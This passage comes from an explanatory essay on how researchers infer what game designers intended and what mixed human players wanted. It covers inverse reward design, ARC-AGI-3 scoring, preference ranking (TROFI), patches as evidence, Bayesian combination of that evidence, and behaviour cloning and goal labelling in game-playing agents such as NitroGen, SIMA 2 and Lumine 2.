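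Z(w) is difficult to calculate when there are many possible scores, because the program must work out how a player would pursue each one. An approximation avoids this by working out only how a player pursuing the actual score would play the tested levels. The program then runs maximum-entropy IRL as if it had β recordings of that play. This treats the score as a small set of demonstrations known to come from the designer.

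Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested IRD on a simulated robot that had to reach a target while keeping off the grass. The reward was written for maps of dirt and grass, but about 5% of each new map was lava. Any value for lava would have produced the same behaviour on the original maps, so the robot remained uncertain about lava's value. It planned for the worst reward it considered plausible, and so drove into lava less often than a robot that took the written reward literally. The drawback is that such a robot would also avoid unfamiliar things that are valuable, such as a pot of gold.

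Applying this to a commercial game would be harder, because a researcher would have to know which levels the designer had in mind and which other scores they considered. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, also takes both as known. In the lava experiments, the researchers wrote the rewards themselves, so the experiments didn't test the mistakes real designers make. The researchers also acknowledge that their model treats a designer's errors as independent, whereas a person may repeat the same error.

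MiniDungeons shows another possible error. Its makers wanted to see different styles of play, which the IRD formula can't represent because it gives the designer a single goal. Many of the game's treasures lay off the direct path, so in an IRD calculation the treasure counter would be good evidence that the makers wanted treasure hunting above all.

### Keys, doors and games without instructions

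Designers also show players what to do through pictures. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much players rely on these pictures. They built a small platform game with ladders, spikes, a pink enemy, a key and a door. The only reward came from reaching the door after taking the key. They asked people to finish as fast as possible and paid them for finishing, but didn't say what finishing involved. They then redrew the game in several ways without changing the layout or the rules, and recruited 120 new people for each version.

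| Version | Average time | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 minutes | 3.3 |
| Objects drawn as plain coloured blocks | 4.3 minutes | 11.1 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 minutes | 13.7 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 minutes | 20.2 |
| All visual clues about objects hidden | 20 minutes | 40 |

Nearly everyone who played the original game reached the key before the door, but only 42 of the 120 who played the version with plain blocks did. Both groups had the same instructions and pay, so they presumably wanted the same thing, and only the first group could guess how to get it. An IRL method given only the players' positions might instead infer that the first group liked keys more.

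A picture of a key is therefore useful evidence of what the designer expected players to do, but the usual logs of positions and moves omit it. Such pictures are reliable evidence only if the designer isn't trying to mislead players. People took longer with misleading pictures than with plain blocks, and a researcher who inferred the designer's intent from them would probably also do worse than one who ignored the pictures.

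*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents by the ARC Prize Foundation, deliberately removes most of these clues. Its games appear on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, with no words, numbers or recognisable objects such as keys, and they can't use green to mean "go". Nobody tells players the rules or the goal, so they have to experiment. The first level is easy so that they can learn the basics.

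The score compares an agent with people seeing the same game for the first time. Ten members of the public try each game. For each level, the foundation ranks the people who finished from fewest actions to most, and uses the upper median (e.g. third place out of four or five) as the human baseline. It then divides the baseline by the agent's number of actions and squares the result, so an agent that takes 100 actions where the baseline is 10 gets 1% for that level. Later levels count for more.

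Even this baseline involved a judgement about what players were trying to do. Testers got a fixed fee of at least $115, plus $5 for each game they solved. A few raced through the games, giving up on hard ones to look for easy ones, and the foundation excluded their sessions because these testers seemed to have misunderstood how they were paid. Perhaps they did understand, since skipping hard games is a sensible way to collect more bonuses. The exclusion is reasonable for measuring how well people can play, but the foundation could make it only because it already knew what it wanted from the testers.

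Agents have improved quickly at these games. The best score at the launch in March 2026 was 0.5%. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves its reasoning between requests, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that in results released on 4 December, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with an adapter, while Claude Fable 5.2 led the standard setup with 81.2%. In *VISTA*, Han, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 access to every past frame, and it finished all 25 public games with 57.4% fewer actions than the human baseline.

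### What a win signal confirms

These agents have crucial help in inferring a designer's intent, because a level ends when the player meets its win condition. In *Schema*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) write this condition as an unknown function G, where G(s) = 1 if the situation s counts as success. Their agent can guess the goal, write the guess as a small program and plan a route towards it. If the guess is wrong, the level doesn't end, and the agent can try another.

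*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that works in much the same way. The agent tests ideas about the rules in short bursts of moves and keeps files of those it has confirmed and those it has ruled out. Without a win signal, it could still learn that a switch opens a door, but it couldn't confirm that the designer wanted the door open.

Guessing hidden rules and goals can still be hard. *DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 70 text games with hidden rules and win conditions. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18 unaided, and 69 when the researchers described the rules and win condition in plain language. Since the description covered both, we don't know how much of the improvement came from knowing the goal. Newer systems need less help. Zeng and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra, using their software, won all 21 public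 games without a description.

Even a clear win signal may fit several goals. If the exit is yellow and always in the top right corner, a player can't tell whether the goal is to reach the yellow square or the corner until a later level puts the yellow square somewhere else. In MiniDungeons 2, runners and treasure collectors both win by reaching the exit, so the win signal can't show which style of play the designer intended. The signal would be more useful in NetHack, where it distinguishes a player who ascends from one who only collects points.

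The ARC Prize Foundation also wants more than a win. If people need 20 actions for a level and an agent finds an exploit that takes two, the agent wins, but the foundation credits it as only 1.15 times as efficient as the baseline. The foundation says this limit stops one odd level from distorting the average, but it also means that a player gains little from finding a huge shortcut.

### Asking someone who speaks for the designer

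A more direct approach is to show recordings to the designer and ask which they prefer. Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues (2025), in *TROFI*, most of them at the games company Electronic Arts, propose this for studios that have plenty of recorded play but no suitable reward function. Their method has four steps:

1. Somebody ranks a small sample of the recordings from worst to best.
2. A neural network learns a reward that gives higher totals to stretches of the higher-ranked recordings.
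3. The program uses this reward to label every moment in the whole collection.
4. An artificial player learns from the labelled collection without playing the game. It tries to earn a high reward while staying fairly close to the recorded actions.

The second step applies the Bradley–Terry model to the total reward of each stretch of play. Here the answers can all come from one person whose aims are the ones we want, which avoids the compromise that comes from pooling different people's answers.

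The researchers compared TROFI with behaviour cloning, training on the true reward, and training on a constant reward. Higher scores are better.

| Recordings | Cloning | Constant reward | TROFI | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2D robot, medium and expert play | 12.0 | 17.3 | 111.1 | 110.2 |
| Hopper robot, medium and expert play | 89.6 | 63.2 | 99.8 | 98.4 |
| 3D city game | 33.8 | 33.1 | 34.5 | 34.4 |

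The rankings clearly helped on the robots, and ranking 5% of the recordings usually worked about as well as ranking them all. For Hopper, 5% can be only ten recordings. In the 3D game, TROFI matched the performance of the true reward, but a constant reward did nearly as well, so this test hardly depended on getting the reward right.

In these experiments the program, not a designer, ranked the recordings by their true reward. Sestini and colleagues leave tests with people for later. The recordings in the 3D game came from an artificial player in training, so they differed mainly in how well they pursued one goal. The experiments therefore show that correct rankings can replace a written reward, but they don't show that a designer can rank runners against collectors consistently.

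Choosing between goals already recovered by a mixture model should take fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. Suppose the designer ranks a pair of recordings according to their real goal 90% of the time. One preference for a collector's run over a runner's then favours treasure over speed by 9 to 1, and three such preferences favour it by 729 to 1. The researcher should pair a runner with a collector deliberately, because only about 42% of pairs drawn at random from 70 runners and 30 collectors would contain one of each. The two players should also be about equally skilled, because a designer who wants treasure may still prefer a skilful run to the exit over a treasure hunt that ends in the first corridor.

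Rankings can also point to a goal that nobody pursued. If the designer prefers two treasures to one and one to none, a reward fitted to those rankings may imply that six would be best, even if no recorded player opened more than two. This extrapolates beyond the data, and the designer may think three is enough.

### Learning from patches

A patch provides a different comparison, between the game as it was and the game as the designer chose to make it. Studios have both removed and preserved the tricks that speedrunners use, for example. A patch supports a limited inference, that whoever made it probably expected the new version to produce better play, by enough to justify the work. We can write this as

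P(patch | w) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (gain − cost)))

where the gain is w · (φ_after − φ_before), the improvement in play that the designer expects, and the cost is the trouble of making the change.

Suppose the designer adds a door to the three-route level that opens only after the player has found three treasures. The 70 runners now have to take route B, and the 30 collectors still take C. The average number of treasures per run rises from 1.8 to 3.9, and the average number of steps from 19 to 29.5. With the same values as before, the door is worth 1.05 to a designer who wants treasure and -1.05 to one who wants speed. If β is 1, how strongly the door indicates the designer's goal depends on how much effort it takes to add.

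| Cost of the patch | Odds if the designer makes the patch | Odds if the designer doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.9 to 1 for treasure | 2.9 to 1 for speed |
| 3 | 7.3 to 1 for treasure | 1.1 to 1 for speed |

A patch that took a lot of work is good evidence that the designer cared about what it changed, but we can infer almost nothing from the absence of such a patch. We also can't use a patch to learn about anything it left unchanged. For example, if the door has no effect on how often players fight, we can't use it to infer whether the designer likes fighting.

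A change may have several explanations. The designer may have added the door because running past the first room crashed the game, or because players complained that the level was too short. We can be more confident when the people who made the change have published their reasons. The ARC Prize Foundation considered a game for its benchmark only if at least two of the ten testers finished it. It sent the others back to their developers, and watched video replays to find where people got stuck. Because it published this standard, we know that the changes the developers then made were meant to make the games solvable for ordinary people. Somebody who saw only the old and new versions might have guessed that the developers had changed their minds about the goal.

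### Putting the evidence together

We can now return to the 70 runners and 30 collectors and consider all the evidence at once. Let H be one of the four possible answers (the designer welcomes treasure only, speed only, both or neither). If the pieces of evidence are independent once we know H, then

P(H | evidence) ∝ P(H) × P(score | H) × P(pictures | H) × P(ranking | H) × P(patch | H)

We need the recordings to find the two goals, but they have no separate factor here because we assume nothing about how designers influence players.

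Suppose the designer tested the treasure score on the three-route level, drew a trail of coins leading to the treasure, preferred a collector's run to a runner's, and later added the door at no cost. The numbers for the score and the patch come from the calculations above, and the others are illustrative guesses. A designer who welcomes both goals is equally likely to choose either way each time, so every number in that row is 0.5. We use the same numbers for "neither" because we have no better estimate.

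| The designer welcomes | Score | Coins | Ranking | Patch | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasure only | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.506 |
| Speed only | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.0003 |
| Both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0625 |
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0625 |

The evidence favours treasure over speed as the designer's goal by about 1,900 to 1, although most players were runners. The final probabilities also depend on the prior, so the evidence alone doesn't determine the answer.

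| Prior for treasure, speed, both, neither | Treasure only | Speed only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30%, 30%, 20%, 20% | 86% | under 0.1% | 7% | 7% |
| 10%, 10%, 70%, 10% | 50% | under 0.1% | 43% | 6% |
| 50%, 50%, 0%, 0% | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | 0% | 0% |

The second prior might suit a studio known for games that allow many styles of play. More comparisons would help here, since a designer who likes both styles should sometimes prefer the runner. If the designer chose the collector in three more pairs, the probability of "treasure only" would rise from 50% to 86%.

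The third researcher is nearly certain only because they ruled out two of the answers at the start, and no amount of evidence can raise the probability of an answer whose prior is zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues likewise don't expect IRD to work well unless the prior includes something close to the true reward. "Neither" is especially hard to handle because it isn't a definite goal. We can't calculate how likely a designer with some unknown aim would be to add the door, so the 0.5 is only a placeholder. If the researcher suspects that the designer wanted players to sneak past the monsters, they need to define that as a separate reward and work out what score, pictures and patches it would lead to.

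The answer also depends on assumptions about independence. A designer who ranks recordings by looking at the score on the screen has supplied the same evidence twice. With the first prior, leaving out the ranking lowers the probability of "treasure only" from 86% to 77%. If the researcher restores the assumption that each player independently has a 60% chance of adopting the intended goal, the head count favors speed by 11 million to one, which outweighs the 1,900 to one in favor of treasure from everything the designer did.

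## How do game-playing agents learn from mixed human play?

Many developers of game-playing agents use behaviour cloning, without asking what the recorded players wanted. They train a model to predict a player's next action from what the player could see, then let the model play. This works on any recording, whether the player was running for the exit, collecting treasure or looking for bugs. The agent still ends up with something like goals, because it learns its habits from the people in the recordings.

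### What a clone learns

A clone usually learns by maximising the average of ln π(a | h), where a is the player's next action and h is the part of the recording that the model receives. Suppose 100 recordings contain the same h, after which 70 players go left and 30 go right. The average is highest when the model gives left a probability of 70%. With enough data, a clone therefore reproduces how often people took each action. If the people had K intentions, this gives

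π_clone(a | h) = the sum over k of P(k | h) × πₖ(a | h)

where πₖ is the policy of players with intention k, and P(k | h) is the probability that a player has that intention, given h. The clone averages over intentions, and the weights change as h reveals more about the player.

Suppose half the players are collectors, who step towards treasure 80% of the time, and half are runners, who step towards the exit 80% of the time.

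| What the clone has seen | Chance that the player is a collector | Chance that the clone steps towards treasure |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 50% |
| One step towards treasure | 80% | 68% |
| Two steps towards treasure | 94% | 76% |
| Three steps towards treasure | 98% | 79% |

When the clone plays, its own earlier moves become part of h. A clone that receives the whole run so far will therefore tend to settle on one goal, and about half its runs will look like a collector's and half like a runner's. On the three-route level, it would take the short route half the time and the long route half the time. It would never take the middle route, which a single pooled reward predicts for a third of players. This copies the players more faithfully, but if the designer built the level for treasure hunting, the agent would ignore the treasure in half its runs.

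In *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained an agent to imitate human play in *Bleeding Edge*, a team game in which players start on a small island and use one of three jumppads to launch themselves onto the main one. They used 71,940 recordings, or 9,875 hours of play, then ran the agent 1,000 times from the starting island. Across these runs it reached all three jumppads and favoured the middle one, as people did, but in 44% of them it reached no jumppad. Jelley and colleagues attribute these failures partly to differences between the recordings and the test, since people had played 13 characters and the agent always played the same one.

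Real clones may copy the mixture less well than the formula suggests. *Toward Human-AI Alignment in Large-Scale Multi-Player Games* (2024) compared people with another agent trained to play *Bleeding Edge*. The people varied substantially along three dimensions of behaviour, but the agent did not show the same variation. The formula describes a perfect clone with unlimited data, but a model that is slightly wrong everywhere may lose the less common ways of playing first.

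### How an agent drifts between goals

A clone with a short memory can fail to pursue one goal consistently. In the extreme case, it receives no information that distinguishes collectors from runners, so it steps towards treasure with probability one half at every move. Its overall share of treasure steps matches the players' exactly, but its individual runs don't resemble theirs. Over ten moves, 68% of the players take at least eight steps in the same direction, compared with 11% of the clone's runs.

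A little memory makes the clone change goals more slowly. If it remembers its last two moves, it usually continues after two steps towards treasure, but on average it will take two steps in a row towards the exit about nine moves later. A real collector also makes two such mistakes in a row, after about 30 moves on average, but then has an 80% chance of turning back at the next step. The clone has only a 24% chance, because its memory no longer includes the earlier steps towards treasure, and two steps in a row towards the exit usually come from a runner.

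The hero's surroundings can make up for some of the missing memory. A single screen may show someone deep in a side room with a full bag, who is probably a collector, but it won't show what the player saw earlier. In *Bleeding Edge*, people may choose a jumppad according to where the other team is, but Jelley and colleagues' agent received only the last three seconds of play. If a player avoided one side after spotting an opponent there a minute ago, the agent can learn how often people avoid that side but not when.

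Newer agents have longer memories. *Lumine 2* (Zou, 2026) describes an agent that combines the last 24 seconds of play with a memory covering several minutes. *Open AI Agent Lumine 2 Beats Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the longer memory holds the agent's earlier reasoning, so a goal it has put into words can stay in memory after the screens that prompted it are gone. Lumine 2 learned from more than 10,000 hours of play across 134 games. It finished the main story of *Cyberpunk 2077* in 23.7 hours and also completed the *Phantom Liberty* expansion, which was not in its training data. *Lumine* (ByteDance Seed, 2025) describes its predecessor, which was trained on *Genshin Impact* and completed a storyline of about five hours.

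An agent that drifted between goals every few moves could hardly finish a story of that length, so drift is evidently not a fatal problem for large systems. But Zou names memory, along with learning from recent experience, as a main cause of the remaining failures. Better memory helps an agent keep its goal but doesn't affect which goal it starts with.

### Filtering the recordings

Developers have tried filtering mixed play, adding goals to it afterwards, and telling players beforehand what to do. *NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla et al., 2026) filtered public videos. *AceAction-5M* (Zhang, Li et al., 2026) and *Player-1* (Ouyang, Wang et al., 2026) used a vision-language model, which processes pictures and text, to write goals for recorded play. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) used some descriptions written afterwards but also collected play from people following instructions.

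| Project | Human play used | Source of the goals | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NitroGen | 40,000 hours, over 1,000 games | None | Up to 52% higher success on an unseen game than the same model trained from scratch |
| AceAction-5M | 5,028 hours, 42 games | A model, after play | A dataset of about 5.5 million labelled episodes |
| Player-1 | 16.4 hours, 172 games | A model, after play, followed by programmed rewards | Up to 41% of 300 *Minecraft* tasks completed |
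| SIMA 2 | Seven commercial games and three research environments | People, before and after play | About twice the success rate of SIMA 1 |

These results come from different tests, so they can't rank the four approaches.

To train NitroGen, a game-playing agent, Magne and colleagues collected 71,000 hours of videos that include a picture of the player's controller, from which a program can read the button presses. A model trained on all the footage too often pressed nothing, so they kept only stretches in which the player was pressing something at least half the time. These made up about 55% of the total.

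This filter is sensible for its purpose, but it selects for activity rather than any particular goal. It removes footage of people stopping to read or admire the view, and keeps nearly all footage of people in a hurry. Controller displays were originally most common among speedrunners, though other players now use them too. If speedrunners supplied 20% of the raw hours and 90% of their footage passed the filter, they would make up 33% of the final data, even though nobody had decided that the agent should play more like a speedrunner. The videos all come from 818 people who chose to show an audience what they were pressing, so play meant to impress is probably more common there than among players in general.

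NitroGen plays from a single screen at a time and can't receive a written goal. Magne and colleagues found no benefit from adding earlier screens, but they chose test tasks in which the opening screen makes it clear what to do. Such tasks can measure how well an agent fights a boss or crosses a room, but they leave out situations in which a mixture of goals would cause trouble. Ouyang and colleagues report that NitroGen scored zero on the *Minecraft* tasks in the table. It was likely to do badly on them because they come with written instructions, which it can't receive.

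### Writing the goals afterwards

Adding a goal to a recording lets a clone learn π(a | h, g), the probability of an action given the situation and the goal g. The goal stays in the clone's input, so the clone needs less memory to keep pursuing it. If the added goals are correct, the mixture of players causes far less trouble.

Labelling a recording with a goal requires inferring the player's intention. Like a mixture model, a labeller who picks the most likely goal has to weigh how common each goal is and how well it explains the recording. A vision-language model doesn't calculate these separately, but it still needs information about which goals are common and what they look like on screen. That information probably comes from the guides and videos people post about games, which are mostly about finishing them. The problem of telling one goal from another has therefore moved into the labelling,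 where nobody has to state the assumptions.

The labeller has a lot to decide, as the procedure behind AceAction-5M shows. A model looks at up to eight seconds of play at a time and divides it into stretches, starting a new one when the player's main objective or target seems to change. For journeys, it looks for the moment the player arrives at a recognisable place. The program then cuts several clips of different lengths that all end at that moment, and the model writes an instruction to go there. Finally, it joins neighbouring subgoals into a longer task.

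This method treats every arrival as a success, so a lost player who stumbles on a warehouse gets the same kind of label as one who set out for it. Joining subgoals can also make a change of mind look like a plan. If a collector takes three treasures, gets bored and leaves, the natural label is "collect three treasures, then go to the exit", which the player may never have intended.

Short clips make the player's aim even harder to see. Player-1's 6,044 recordings last just under ten seconds on average, and a runner and a collector may do the same thing for ten seconds. The model also generates a line of reasoning for every step. This reasoning plausibly explains what the player did, but there is no record of what the player was thinking.

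Three kinds of player are especially easy to mislabel:

- An explorer who enters a cave to see what is inside will probably be labelled as someone who wanted to reach the cave. An agent trained on that label learns to go to caves on request, but not to be curious about them.
- A player who makes a dangerous jump for an audience looks like someone who wanted to get across.
- A bug hunter who keeps walking into a wall next to the exit looks like someone who is bad at finding the exit.

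A label can be useful even if it is wrong about why the player acted. Training an agent to open doors on command only requires examples of people opening doors, whether they wanted treasure or were showing off. For this purpose, "open the red door" is a good description of the behaviour. It is wrong only if we treat it as a finding about what the player wanted.

### Has anyone measured the errors?

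Researchers have measured several kinds of error, but not errors in inferring why players act as they do. For example, Magne and colleagues recorded their own play in six games and compared the real inputs with the ones their program read from the screen. The program got 96% of button states right, and its joystick readings accounted for 84% of the variation in the true positions.

Zhang and colleagues came closer by having two other models check every label and keeping only the labels that passed both checks. Eight people then reviewed 500 of the remaining recordings, and 95.8% of their assessments were passes. But the reviewers checked whether the labels matched the video and the recorded actions, so "Go to the warehouse" would pass for the lost player, who did go there.

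Even with a 95.8% pass rate for the players' real aims, the labels could be wrong about every player of one kind. Suppose that of 100 players, 50 are runners, 45 are collectors and five are bug hunters, and the labeller describes every bug hunter as heading for the exit. The labels are 95% correct, but one in eleven examples of heading for the exit now shows a player pressing against a wall. No examples are labelled as looking for bugs, so the agent would have no labelled examples of what to do when a user asks it to test the level.

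The researchers' own full-time staff produced part of the AceAction-5M data, so asking them what they were doing as they played would have been fairly easy. Zhang and colleagues don't report doing so, and nobody else appears to have compared such labels with what players said at the time.

In part of the SIMA Team's data, people played freely and later described what they had done. The team warns that these descriptions are "not causally tied to the player's intent", because players wrote them in hindsight. The warning is fair even though the players were describing their own play, and a model that was never in the player's position has less information about what the player intended.

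### Giving players the goal first

The SIMA Team had people play in pairs to link words more closely to actions. A setter watched the screen and gave instructions, and a solver carried them out. In other sessions, players received a task, such as crafting a stone axe, and played until they thought they had finished or time ran out. Raters then judged whether players had succeeded, or which of two attempts was better.

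The setter's instruction is much better evidence of a player's goal than a later guess, but an instruction to craft an axe doesn't specify whether to hurry or to fight on the way. Even when raters knew the task, they didn't always agree on success, so the team collected five ratings of each agent video. Instructions also change what people do. A paid solver who follows orders won't wander off to check whether a wall is solid unless the setter thinks to ask for it.

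Researchers could use the paired sessions to test labels written afterwards. They could hide the setter's words, ask a vision-language model to label the recording, and count how often the label matches what the setter asked for. To test how well the model labels unusual players, they would need setters who sometimes asked for exploring, showing off or bug hunting. This would be a good start, although it would only measure errors about instructed goals, which may be easier to recognise than goals people choose for themselves.

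The SIMA Team also tried to exclude lucky successes when testing its agent. In some tasks, the agent fails if it does too much after reaching the goal. If it stops after gathering the wood, it has probably recognised that it was finished, but if it keeps chopping, it may have been chopping anyway. A similar test could help with human players, since a runner has no reason to stay once the exit is open.

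*Game2Player* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of AI agents instead of human play. The agents turned 568 web games into test environments with 3,436 written tasks, then recorded 307 hours of play. Every recording comes with its task, and a program reads progress directly from the game. Training on this data raised a model's average progress on 50 unseen games from 14.3% to 31.2%.

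Writing the goal in code didn't guarantee it was the right one. When Jiang and colleagues rebuilt 20 of the games as a check, only 65% of the tasks worked correctly at first, rising to 72% after the AI players reported faults. Their training method gives more weight to actions just before progress and less to repeated actions that achieve nothing. That is a good way to teach an agent to finish tasks, but it would give little weight to much of what an explorer does.

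### Steering a clone towards one behaviour

Once a clone can play, developers can use rewards to favour some of its behaviour. For Player-1, Ouyang and colleagues first trained two models on the labelled recordings, then let them practise in 16 artificial games with programmed rewards, such as a point for each target hit. The table shows how many of the *Minecraft* tasks the models completed.

| Model | Before training | After labelled play | After practice with rewards |
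|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller (9 billion parameters) | 9.2% | 10.5% | 38.3% |
| Larger (35 billion parameters) | 7.8% | 23.4% | 41.0% |

The smaller model learned little from the labelled play and a lot from the rewards, while the larger one benefited from both. None of the practice took place in *Minecraft*, so the models had learned skills that carry over to it. But the researchers wrote the rewards and the test supplied the goals, so a model could succeed without understanding the recorded players.

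Jelley and colleagues tried to pick out one behaviour from a mixture. They first trained their *Bleeding Edge* clone on a further 300 successful runs, 100 for each jumppad. It then reached a jumppad 89% of the time and used the three more evenly, as we would expect from that balance of runs.

Next, they chose the left jumppad as the target and compared pairs of the agent's runs. They preferred runs that reached the left pad, then runs that reached another pad, then runs that reached none, and they broke ties in favor of the shorter run. A reward model trained on about 100 of these comparisons predicted the preferences with over 90% accuracy. They estimate that a person could make that many comparisons in less than an hour. After 9,600 practice runs with this reward, the agent consistently went left.

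The right jumppad was much harder. With the same amount of practice, the agent reached it only about 40% of the time. Players can start from four points, two of them on the right, but only 1% of the clone's successful runs to the right pad had begun at those two. The clone almost never reached the pad from there, so the reward had almost no successful runs to reinforce. The researchers solved this by first cloning the 20% of runs that the reward model scored highest, and then having the agent practise.

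Preferences can quickly select a behaviour that the clone already shows fairly often. A rare behaviour is harder to select, and one that no player ever tried may not appear at all.

The experiment shows that developers can control which behaviour an agent copies, but it doesn't show that they can recover what a designer wanted. A formula produced the preferences, and Jelley and colleagues say that real use would generally need feedback from a game designer, who might be less consistent. Training the agent to always go left was also an odd target for this game, because its designers presumably built three jumppads so that players would choose between them as the match changed.

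Lumine 2's results are more relevant to designers' wishes, because the makers of *Cyberpunk 2077* obviously wanted people to be able to finish its main story. But completion times can't show whether the designers would prefer a player who finishes it in 23.7 hours to one who spends 100 hours wandering around the city. None of these projects asked a game's designers beforehand what kinds of play they hoped for and then checked the trained agent against their answer.
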